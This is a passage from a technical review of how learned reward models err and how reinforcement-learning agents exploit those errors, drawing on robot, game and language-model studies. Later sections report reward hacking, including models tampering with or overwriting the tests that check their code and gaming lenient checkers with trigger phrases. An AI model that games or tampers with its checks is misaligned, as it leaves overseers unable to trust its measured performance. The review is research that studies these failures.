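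IMAGINE invents goals by treating two words as interchangeable if swapping them turns one known sentence into another. Because it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". The rule ignores context, so knowing "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" also lets it turn "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". The rule produced 136 new sentences from the training goals. Of these, 56 were achievable (41%, although the paper reports 45%), and all 56 were among the test goals.

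### Goals without examples

The classifier had no positive or negative examples for any of the 136 sentences. The partner never says them, and its silence produces negative examples only for goals it has described before. The classifier therefore has to score "grow green tree" from what it learned about "grow", "green" and "tree" in other sentences.

Colas and colleagues measured how well this works by training the classifier on 50,000 recorded attempts. They reported the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

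F1 = 2 × correct rewards / (2 × correct rewards + false positives + false negatives).

The score was 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on test goals. The test score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A classifier that processed the whole scene at once, instead of object by object, scored 0.60 on training goals and 0.22 on test goals.

Two reward models with an F1 of 0.64 can make very different errors. One might give 64 correct rewards and 36 false ones, and miss 36 successes. Another might give 64 correct rewards and no false ones, but miss 72 successes. An agent could learn the goal from the second model, though slowly, while the first would also reward it for the wrong behaviour.

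The clearest failure involved the word "flower", which appeared in eight of the test goals but which the partner never used. IMAGINE's encoder receives each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's own position. Training therefore multiplied the weights for "flower" by 0 in every example, so they kept their random starting values. These values help to determine α when the encoder receives "grasp any flower". The classifier also failed to reason by elimination, which the paper notes a correct answer would require. It would have had to infer that the only type of object without a known name was the flower.

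The flower goals can't account for the whole fall in F1. If the score is an average over the 64 test goals, a classifier that failed on all eight flower goals and was perfect on the rest would still score 0.88. Some errors must have come from new combinations of familiar words.

IMAGINE only recombines words it has received, so it could not generate a goal about flowers itself. Reward errors on unfamiliar words matter for agents that take goals from people or from a language model. These errors are a smaller problem for today's reward models than they were for IMAGINE's, because a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) was trained on nearly every household word. Unfamiliar objects, robots and camera angles remain a problem.

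### A reward that generalised correctly

A reward model can also generalise better than the policy it trains. In Playground, animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The partner described growing animals but never growing plants. Before IMAGINE began to practise invented goals, its policy brought plants food and water equally often, as if they were animals.

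The classifier gave a reward only when the agent brought water. Once the agent started practising goals such as "grow green tree", it gradually brought plants more water, although nobody had told it that plants could grow. Across all test goals, the policy's success rate was 76% with invented goals and 51% without them.

The likely reason is that animals and plants grow with the same outcome but by different means. The classifier could apply what it had learned about animals, that growing means getting bigger, while the policy had to discover a new way to make plants grow. A reward model should therefore be most accurate on new goals whose successes look like those of old goals, even if the agent has to reach them differently. For a robot that has practised with mugs, "put the bowl in the dishwasher" is such a goal, but "tidy the mugs" is not, because success would look different.

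### Goals that nothing can satisfy

The other 80 of IMAGINE's 136 invented goals were unachievable. The true reward for such a goal is always 0, so the reward model can't give a false negative, and every reward it gives is a false positive. With a false positive rate of 5%, 1,000 attempts to grow a lamp would produce about 50 rewards. From the rewards alone, the agent could not tell this goal from a difficult one that it had begun to achieve.

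An exact reward avoids this problem. Teodorescu and colleagues gave one agent a list of 14 real goals and 100 nonsense ones, each made of "a substance called" and an invented word. Its final score was 67.7, compared with 71.9 for their standard agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their reward function searched the game's text for the exact words, so it could never reward a nonsense goal, whereas a learned reward could. Colas and colleagues suggested training several reward models and dropping the goals on which they disagree, but left this for later work.

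### Successes that are too rare to learn from

Some goals are achievable but so hard that the agent almost never reaches them by chance. Teodorescu and colleagues let an agent act at random in ScienceWorld's kitchen for 800,000 steps and counted how often it met each of their 14 goals. It found the freezer open and empty 4,975 times, water 473 times, and water in a running sink 68 times. It never froze or boiled water. A classifier trained only on this agent's experience would have thousands of positive examples of an open freezer and none of ice.

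Even when a few successes exist, the many examples of easier goals can crowd them out. Teodorescu and colleagues' agent scored 17.2 on the hard goals when they replayed stored experience in proportion to the amount stored for each goal, and 50.5 when they gave every goal an equal share, though both scores varied greatly between runs. This experiment concerned the policy, but the same imbalance affects a reward model trained on the same stored experience. IMAGINE addressed it by making 20% of the examples for each goal positive in every training batch.

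Balancing the data in this way makes success look more common than it is. Suppose a state is four times as common among successes as among failures. In a batch with 20% successes, the odds that this state is a success are (0.2 / 0.8) × 4 = 1, so a well-fitted classifier outputs 0.5. If only 1% of the agent's real attempts succeed, the true odds are (0.01 / 0.99) × 4, or about 0.04. A reward threshold of 0.5 would then reward the agent in states where it has really succeeded about one time in 25. Balancing also can't add variety, so if the agent has reached a goal three times, the classifier is trained on the same three successes again and again.

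### LMA3 and the language model as judge

LMA3, from 2023, avoided the shortage of examples by using a model that already had some common sense. Its agent acted in a text-based kitchen for 25 steps at a time. After each attempt, GPT-3.5 read the record and listed up to ten goals the agent had achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. This hindsight relabelling needed no fixed list of goals, and it let the agent collect about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 attempts.

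The model sometimes listed things that had not happened, so Colas and colleagues added a second check. In a separate prompt, they gave GPT-3.5 the same record and asked whether the agent had achieved each goal on the list, as well as the goal it had been attempting. If the two steps made independent mistakes, the check would remove most of the false labels. For example, if 20% of the listed goals were false and the check was right 91% of the time, only about 2% of the goals that passed would be false. But the same model performed both steps on the same text, so it may often have repeated its mistakes.

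The relabelling also missed some successes because the model had described other parts of the attempt. Colas and colleagues searched the agent's stored attempts with exact checks for 69 ordinary kitchen goals. They found that the agent had reached about 98% of these goals but had not labelled every success.

LMA3 stored one action sequence for each goal and replaced it whenever it found a shorter one, so a false positive could do lasting damage. A sequence that skipped a necessary step but was wrongly judged successful would be shorter, so it would replace the one that worked.

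Colas and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on 100 attempts, of which 56 were successes and 44 were failures. The model was wrong on 9% of each, or about five missed successes and four false positives. Because the false positive rate is estimated from so few errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 4% to 21%.

### How rare success makes rewards unreliable

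The earlier example of a robot with 20 successes in 1,000 attempts is one case of a general formula. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, t the share of successes that the model rewards, and f the share of failures that it rewards. The chance that a rewarded attempt was a real success is

P(success | reward) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

For LMA3, t = 0.91 and f = 0.09. If half of all attempts succeed, the share of rewards that are correct is 0.455 / (0.455 + 0.045), or 91%. If 1% succeed, the share is 0.0091 / (0.0091 + 0.0891), or about 9%. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval.

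| Attempts that truly succeed | Rewards that are right if f = 4% | If f = 9% | If f = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 91% | 81% |
| 10% | 72% | 53% | 33% |
| 1% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

The 100 sampled attempts were split almost evenly between successes and failures, so the sample resembles the top row. A new and difficult goal belongs in the bottom row, where most rewards are false even on the most favourable estimate. For 90% of rewards to be right when 1% of attempts succeed, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take around 3,000 labelled failures with no false positives, whereas LMA3's evaluation included 44 labelled failures.

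The calculation depends on how the agent chooses which goals to check against which attempts. LMA3's relabelling step proposes goals that the attempt seems to have achieved, so p is probably high for these and the errors matter less. This does not raise p for the goal that the agent was actually attempting. IMAGINE's relabelling makes the problem worse because it scans 40 candidate goals for each stored step and, half of the time, prefers one that the reward model accepts. If the state satisfies none of the 40 and the model wrongly accepts each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, provided the errors are independent.

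False rewards have outnumbered correct ones on a real robot too. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm succeeded 20% of the time at the start. During training, the reward model RoboReward 4B reported 51 successes, of which only 6 were real. It often gave full marks when the robot had moved the wrong object. Rare success was only part of the cause, since 20% is not especially low. A reported success also ended the attempt, so a false report could stop the robot before it finished the task. In a separate run with the researchers' own reward model, Robometer, all 18 reported successes were real.

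### Tests on unfamiliar tasks and robots

Recent measurements suggest that a new task in a familiar setting causes fewer errors than a new setting does. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter VLM on about 52,600 robot episodes to judge success or failure. He tested it on a robot arm and workspace from its training data, and on eight new combinations of laboratory, robot and camera view. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

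| Model | Familiar setting (268 episodes) | Unfamiliar settings (459 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Robot training added seven percentage points in the familiar setting and nothing in the unfamiliar ones. But even before this training, the model did worse in the unfamiliar settings, as did the general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which saw fewer frames of each video. Part of the drop must therefore come from the unfamiliar videos being harder to judge, and only part from the limits of what RoboJev learned.

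Chen also kept two tasks out of the robot training, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, and tested them in the familiar setting. RoboJev's balanced accuracy on these 80 episodes was 92.5%, close to its overall figure, and GPT-6 Astra's was 96.3%. This is encouraging for autotelic agents, because a robot that invents a goal usually does so in a kitchen it has already seen. But two tasks are a small sample, and people chose both. Each also has a clear outcome, unlike many goals an agent might invent.

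Scoring new tasks may not require special training either. *TOPReward* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B, a general VLM with no reward training, to score 279 robot attempts. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer, which had reward training.

A yes-or-no reward needs a suitable threshold as well as good ranking. When Chen tested Robometer in the unfamiliar settings, it ranked a random success above a random failure 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 60%. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable there and were often too low, which would lead to false negatives. Chen recommends choosing the threshold with labelled attempts from the new setting, but no such attempts exist for a goal that the agent has just invented.

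## How a learning agent exploits reward errors

The error rates given so far come from fixed sets of attempts. During training the attempts change, because the agent repeats what earned a reward and drops what didn't. An error on a rarely visited state has little effect at first, but if it is a false positive, the agent will tend to visit that state more often.

### Why maximisation finds the errors

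An agent that maximises a learned reward tends to choose behaviours whose scores are inflated by error. Suppose the kitchen robot tries 100 useless ways of handling a mug, each with a true value of 0. The reward model's scores for them have random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These errors mostly cancel out in the average score, which is close to 0, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest score will be about 2.5, and the robot learns to repeat the behaviour that received it. With 10,000 ways to choose from, the highest score would be about 3.9, so a robot that explores more also finds larger errors.

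This is the basic mechanism of reward hacking, in which an agent gains high measured reward through behaviour that earns little true reward. It only works if the error recurs when the agent repeats the behaviour. If the reward model made a new random error at each attempt, the robot would repeat the high-scoring behaviour, get an ordinary score and try something else.

The timing of rewards can make a small error more attractive than a real success. Take a discount factor of 0.95. The robot is 20 steps from putting the mug in the dishwasher, which pays 1 and ends the attempt. The reward model also wrongly pays 0.1 when the mug stands beside the dishwasher, a state that the robot can reach in 5 steps. The discounted values are:

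- the true goal, paid once: 0.95²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.36
- the false reward, paid at every step: 0.95⁵ × 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.95⁵ × 0.1 / 0.05 ≈ 1.55
- the false reward, paid once: 0.95⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

If the reward model gives a false reward at every step, a robot that maximises its return perfectly will leave the mug beside the dishwasher permanently. A false reward of just 0.024 per step would be enough. The result also depends on how often the true goal gives a reward. Lin and colleagues note that a reward R collected at every step from now on is worth R / (1 − γ), which here is 20 times R. If the dishwasher also gave a reward of 1 at every step, it would be worth about 7.2, and the robot would ignore the false reward.

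A false reward that can be collected only once does not trap a robot that knows the value of the true goal. A robot that is still learning may not know that value, because it has no reason to expect a reward for loading the dishwasher until it has done so at least once. Until then, the false reward of 0.08 may be the best it has found.

### Low test error does not guarantee low regret

An agent's regret is the true return of the best possible policy minus the true return of the policy it learned. People usually judge a reward model by its test error, which is its average error on a fixed set of examples. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of test error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a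 reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. The problem persists when training penalises the policy for moving away from a trusted starting policy.

A short calculation shows how both results can hold. Let ε be the test error, and let d be the smallest probability that any state has in the test data. An error at one state adds at least d times its size to the test error, so no single error can exceed ε / d. Errors of that size at every step can change a policy's return by at most ε / (d(1 − γ)). The true best policy may look worse than it is by that much, and the learned one better, so

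regret ≤ 2ε / (d(1 − γ)).

In a kitchen with 10,000 equally common states and γ = 0.95, keeping regret below 0.1 would require a test error of 0.00000025. A real kitchen has far more states, and a test set leaves most of them out, so d is 0 and the formula gives no guarantee.

In the dishwasher example, suppose the mug stands beside the dishwasher in one test image out of 1,000, and the reward model is wrong only about that image. Its test error is 0.0001. The robot trained on this reward model never loads the dishwasher, so its regret is 0.36, the maximum possible in this example.

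Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They fine-tuned CLIP on 80,000 trajectory-instruction pairs from the game Crafter, until about 98% of the rewards it gave on held-out data were correct. Agents trained with these rewards scored 9.4 and 10.8 on the game's benchmark, while an agent trained without them scored 16.8. The false rewards don't account for the whole difference. The instructions also hindered the agents by laying out a fixed plan for mining a diamond without covering what to do when a zombie attacked.

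More evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model practises mathematics or programming, and a checker (a program or another language model) rewards the answers it accepts. Researchers often know the right answer independently, so they can track the true reward alongside the measured one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checkers and concluded that a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of examples only roughly predicts the results of training. In one study, a checker that was far more accurate than another improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points. In another study, which did not involve reinforcement learning, a checker correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing.

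### A rising reward and no successes

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports an experiment on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The agent's only reward was a VLM's yes-or-no judgment, based on camera images, of whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, this reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

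The VLM tended to report success too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut. Picking up the nut is a necessary step, so rewarding it may have helped at first. But once the agent could earn the full reward that way, it had no reason to go on to the peg.

The task itself was possible. In a wider comparison on four tasks that included Assemble-Nut, agents trained on the true reward reached peak success rates of roughly 60% to 80%. Most of the VLM rewards in that comparison, including RoboReward, produced hardly any successes, although RoboReward's 8B version had trained a real arm fairly well in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The judge in the main experiment was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. A stronger judge would probably make fewer mistakes, but even the best models in FailBench scored close to chance on assembly tasks.

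### Errors that average out and errors that an agent can repeat

Reward errors don't always end this badly. Let t and f again be the shares of successes and failures that the reward model rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what happens when the errors are random, so that every success has the same chance t of a reward and every failure the same chance f. They analysed a training method that is common for language models. It samples a group of answers to each question, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In their analysis, the model's success rate p changes at a speed of

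η · (t − f) / σ · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other term is positive, so the sign of t − f decides the direction. If t is larger, the model improves until it always succeeds, and the errors only slow it down. If f is larger, the model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and corrupted its rewards by varying amounts.

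Their result makes the earlier figures for LMA3 less discouraging. With t = 0.91 and f = 0.09, only 9% of rewards are correct when 1% of attempts succeed. But a rewarded attempt is then nine times as likely to be a success as an average attempt, so an agent that imitates its rewarded attempts will improve, though slowly. By the formula, progress at a success rate of 1% is nearly 400 times slower than at 50%.

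The problem is the assumption that errors are random. A VLM that mistakes a mug beside the dishwasher for a mug inside it will probably make the same mistake again, and the robot can learn to put the mug beside the dishwasher. Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the agent can find and reproduce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check, and then built errors into the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

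"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because each came with its own way of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which was mostly correct. Models that learned to write "python" produced something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measured the difference with the "conditional advantage", which is how far the true reward of answers with the trigger is above or below the group's average. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before doing any harm.

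A kitchen robot learning to load a mug into a dishwasher could encounter both kinds of reward error. A false reward for carrying the mug close to the dishwasher resembles the "Certainly" example, because successful attempts also pass through that state. The robot might also get a false reward when the dishwasher door is shut. This is like the "python" example, because the robot can't load the dishwasher with the door shut.

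Removing some of the errors can even make the trained model worse. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain margin of the correct one, and accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the margin so that it covered only answers too high or only answers too low. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the errors all pushed them in one direction.

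These errors were artificial, but models also find natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. After a model was trained on this judge's verdicts, 94% of its answers were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a case where natural false positives did almost no harm. A popular set of short programming problems has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained identical models on these tests and on a stricter set of about 105 tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the false rewards went to programs with real bugs. But on new problems the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, and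 false rewards did not become more common during training.

The mistakes in Zhang's experiment had little in common. The 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different, so there was no single trick to learn. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models might still find something to exploit. A learned reward model for household goals is probably more like the language model judges than like these tests, because one network scores every goal and a trick that works for one goal may work for others.

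### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Many researchers, including Lin and colleagues (2019), hold that false positives do more harm than false negatives. A false positive draws the agent to a state where it has not reached the goal. After a false negative, the agent can still learn from other successes that are rewarded. Lin and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. In one version they turned each negative reward into a positive one with a fixed probability, and in the other they did the reverse. The arm could learn even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

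When successes are rare, though, equal error rates do not produce equal numbers of errors. If 1% of the gripper's positions count as successes, a rate of 10% either adds about ten false rewards for every true one or removes one true reward in ten. The errors were also random, so the arm had no particular wrong position to return to. The experiment therefore shows what happens when false rewards far outnumber true ones, but it doesn't really test the argument about being drawn to the wrong state.

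#### The theorem about pessimism

Huang and colleagues gave a theoretical argument. They treat the reward model's scores as a heuristic h(s), a guess at the return still to come from state *s*. They call the heuristic pessimistic if it never promises more than a look one step ahead can justify:

max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (average of h(s′)) ] ≥ h(s).

They then use a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021, which splits an agent's shortfall from the best policy into two parts. One comes from imperfect training. The other is a bias that comes from the heuristic, and its upper limit is proportional to B₁ + B₂, where

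B₁ = discounted sum of V(s) − h(s) along the best policy's path,

B₂ = discounted sum of h(s) − W(s) along the agent's own path.

V(s) is the best true return available from *s*, and W(s) is the best return available once the heuristic is added to the rewards. If the heuristic is pessimistic, B₂ is never positive, and B₁ alone limits the bias. A single false positive can break this condition. B₂ may then become positive, and it can keep growing because the agent's own path leads to more and more states that the heuristic overrates.

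The theorem compares upper limits on the harm, which is weaker than comparing the harm itself. False negatives still lower h, which raises B₁. The theorem also assumes that each instruction corresponds to definite states, and that the agent still receives the true reward when it completes the whole task. This last assumption matters most here, because an autotelic agent usually has no reward other than the learned one. If its reward model misses every success at a goal, the agent has no other reward to guide it toward that goal.

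#### Tests with controlled errors

Huang and colleagues also tested artificial reward models that had access to the game's internal data. In the first test, one model left out x% of the states that should have earned a reward. The other left out none but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. Small one-time rewards evidently harm an agent that hasn't yet learned where the larger rewards are, even though the discount example suggests an agent should ignore them. This comparison is also uneven, since x% of a map is a much larger area than x% of a handful of target states.

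The second test used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent had to leave through a particular door. All the agents below also received a novelty bonus, an extra reward for observations they had rarely seen.

| Reward for following the instructions | Total reward over training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Correct, plus a small reward for coming near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
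| Correct targets, but in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |

The last row is equivalent to a reward model that misses every success, and its agents did far better than those in the two rows with false positives. Agents that could collect the rewards in any order kept returning for the "walk left to the door" reward, although the door needs a key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward, so the best policy was the same as before, but most of the agents never found it.

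In the same experiment, however, agents without the novelty bonus all failed when they received no reward for following instructions, and all succeeded when they received the correct reward. Missing every success was therefore nearly harmless only when agents also had the novelty bonus to learn from. Huang and colleagues add that their tasks, which had extremely rare rewards, may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

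Gumbsch and colleagues compared natural errors in a task where a robot had to pick up a can and put it in its place. Their VLM recognised every success but accepted 26% of the clips in which the robot had not finished. After they reworded the instruction, it accepted none of these clips but missed 31% of the successes. This lowered t − f slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69, yet the robot learned the task much better. They measured these rates on clips from only three demonstrations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

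#### A case where false negatives did the damage

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong, and had two language models recheck them. Both models judged 87,000 of these answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. In most cases the answer differed from the reference only in wording, format or notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how often the checker rejects a correct answer. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the answers that both models had accepted by hand and found one mistake.

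They then tracked the errors during training. Because the training compares answers within a group, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight of its answers score 0. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the questions, but all eight answers were actually wrong for only about 35%. The model had answered the other 15% correctly at least once, and Xu and colleagues argue that hard questions with a few successes are the most useful ones to learn from. Newly discovered goals are similar, since the robot may reach one only once in a hundred attempts and needs that success to be rewarded.

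*TinyV* also proves that false negatives make the policy change less at each step, assuming that correct rewards would raise the success rate at every step but never double it. The theorem uses the size of this change as its measure of learning, so it supports the claim that false negatives slow training, but it doesn't show that the final policy is worse.

Gupta and Joshi report that the final policy was somewhat worse with the original checker, averaging 51.8, compared with 54.5 after a second model had corrected many of the checker's false negatives. That loss is worth avoiding, though much smaller than the collapse caused by rewarding the word "python". *TinyV* therefore shows that false negatives do harm, but it does not overturn the view that false positives are more dangerous.

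#### When each error dominates

For random errors, the formula from Rad and colleagues gives a fairly precise comparison of false positives and false negatives. If one reward model wrongly rewards 20% of failures and another misses 20% of successes, with no other errors in either, t − f is 0.8 for both, but σ differs. When 1% of attempts succeed, the model with false positives rewards about a fifth of all attempts, which gives a σ of 0.41. With false negatives, σ is only 0.09, and learning is about 4.5 times faster. When 99% of attempts succeed, the two values of σ are swapped, and false negatives slow learning more.

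False positives therefore slow learning more at the start, and false negatives slow it more near the end. Rad and colleagues derive the second claim themselves. After a long training time n, the remaining share of failures shrinks in proportion to 1/n² without false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/n with them. The start of learning matters more for an agent that keeps discovering goals.

If the errors are systematic, the outcome depends on what the agent can do about them. An agent can usually learn to avoid false negatives that affect only some of its successes. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and gradually caught up. An agent can't avoid the errors when the reward model misses every way of reaching a goal. If the reward model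 can't recognise blue mugs, the robot can still learn "put a mug in the dishwasher" with the white ones, but it will never get a reward for "put the blue mug in the dishwasher". Such false negatives are as bad as errors can be, because the agent can't learn the goal at all, and adding a few random false positives would make little difference.

Systematic false positives dominate when the agent can produce them easily and they lead away from the goal. They can also hide the agent's failure, as in Assemble-Nut, where the measured reward went up. With false negatives, an observer can see that something is wrong because the agent gets no reward for the goal and shows no apparent progress.

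### Sudden failures as agents become more capable

An agent can exploit only the errors it can reach, so a reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) first studied this systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings, including road traffic and epidemic control, and trained agents of increasing capability on each. With five of the nine rewards, the more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly when the agent's neural network reached a certain size.

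In one example, cars joined a motorway from a slip road, and an agent controlled some of the cars. It was meant to keep journeys short, but its reward was the average speed of the traffic. Agents with small networks learned to merge smoothly, but those with networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the people in the stopped cars made no progress.

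Greater capability didn't always lead to failure. In Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. The more capable agents flew further, passed more checkpoints and scored more points, though some agents found a bug that held the plane safely in place at the start of the level. Across most of the settings, the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would have given little warning of failure.

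Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand and varied the size of the network between separate agents. Later work has studied similar questions in language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of logic puzzles in which the model was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether each case had the right label. Trained models began listing the labels one by one instead, and one model did so in up to 74% of the hard puzzles. They did this more often when they reasoned for longer and after more training. In one training run, the measured and true rewards began to diverge only at about step 250. Zhang cites two more studies from 2026 with the same trend. Exploitation grew during training in one, and the gap between measured and real performance widened with program length in the other.

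These results support the trend more strongly than its suddenness, and capability is not the only factor. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, eight models had the chance to overwrite the program that tested their code, and only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. A similar experiment with a model called Phi-4-mini provides the closest parallel to the sudden drops. The model's early attempts to tamper with the test failed and became rarer, so the tampering seemed to have gone away, but later attempts began to work. By the end, 99.9% of its answers exploited the test and 1.2% solved the problem. Such relapses happened most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce, as they are for an agent that has just discovered a difficult goal.

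## How reward errors stall or misdirect exploration

An agent that has learned to exploit a reward error keeps repeating the behaviour that earns the reward, so it gathers less new experience. An autotelic agent may then discover fewer goals, because it finds them by reaching unfamiliar states. It also often uses its record of successes to choose what to practise, so one faulty reward can take practice away from goals that the reward model scores accurately.

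### Settling at a wrongly rewarded state

A novelty bonus shrinks as an observation becomes familiar. One common version equals 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met the observation, so the bonus is 0.1 on the 100th visit and 0.01 on the 10,000th. A false reward doesn't shrink with repetition. If the reward model gives 0.1 whenever the mug stands beside the dishwasher, the kitchen robot at first gets more reward by looking around. Once it has seen every nearby spot more than 100 times, the false reward exceeds the novelty bonus for any of them, and only something new further away could lead the robot to leave.

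False rewards may give an agent many places to settle. Huang and colleagues mapped the false rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and found that they covered much of the screen, including the cliffs that the agent fell off. In games without a fixed camera, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the moment the agent actually reached the goal. Many rewards came too early.

They then compared agents that differed only in any reward added to the game's own. One reward model, Pixl2R, scored single frames, and the other, ELLM-, scored changes over time.

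| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from novelty bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

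On average, agents with only a VLM reward scored 41% to 49% below the agent with only a novelty bonus, and no better than agents with no added reward. The gap varied widely between games, from only 14% to 18% in Montezuma's Revenge, despite widespread false rewards, to 65% to 78% in Minigrid. False positives can't explain the whole gap, because the Minigrid rewards also missed many successes and the Crafter instructions were themselves a poor plan.

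The last two rows give the clearest evidence that the rewards misdirected exploration. These agents had the same novelty bonus as the best agent, but adding a VLM reward cut the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 17.3 in one case and 30.9 in the other. A reward that was useless but not misleading would have left the benefit of the bonus intact.

### Repeating a step that pays

A reward for partial progress can also trap an agent, even if the progress is real. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a very small example with three states. Translated to the kitchen, the states are:

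- **Clean kitchen.** The reward is 0. At each step, a robot that looks for a dirty mug has a small chance ε of finding one and picking it up.
- **Holding a dirty mug.** The reward is −1 per step. The robot can go on holding the mug or load it.
- **Mug loaded.** The reward is a large number M, and the kitchen is clean again.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. A reward model might give +1 for holding a mug, because holding one usually leads to loading it. Full rounds would then earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, but holding the mug forever would earn 1 per step. A robot that maximises this reward would never let go of the mug, and its true reward would be −1 per step, the worst possible. Any reward for holding the mug above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for loading it, would have the same effect.

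Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of value, the reward that an agent acting optimally can still expect from a state, measured relative to its long-run average. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is a number above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the agent ends up holding the mug forever if M is large enough and ε small enough.

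Learned rewards can acquire this flaw from human judgements. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a standard training method assumes that they prefer the one that earned more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this mismatch can make the learned reward equal to V plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons of single steps. A VLM that scores progress might have a similar flaw, because it rewards positions that lead towards success.

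Such a reward is dangerous when the agent can't return to the real goal often and can easily return to a step with high value but a low true reward. Autotelic agents often meet the first condition because many designs end the attempt as soon as the agent succeeds.

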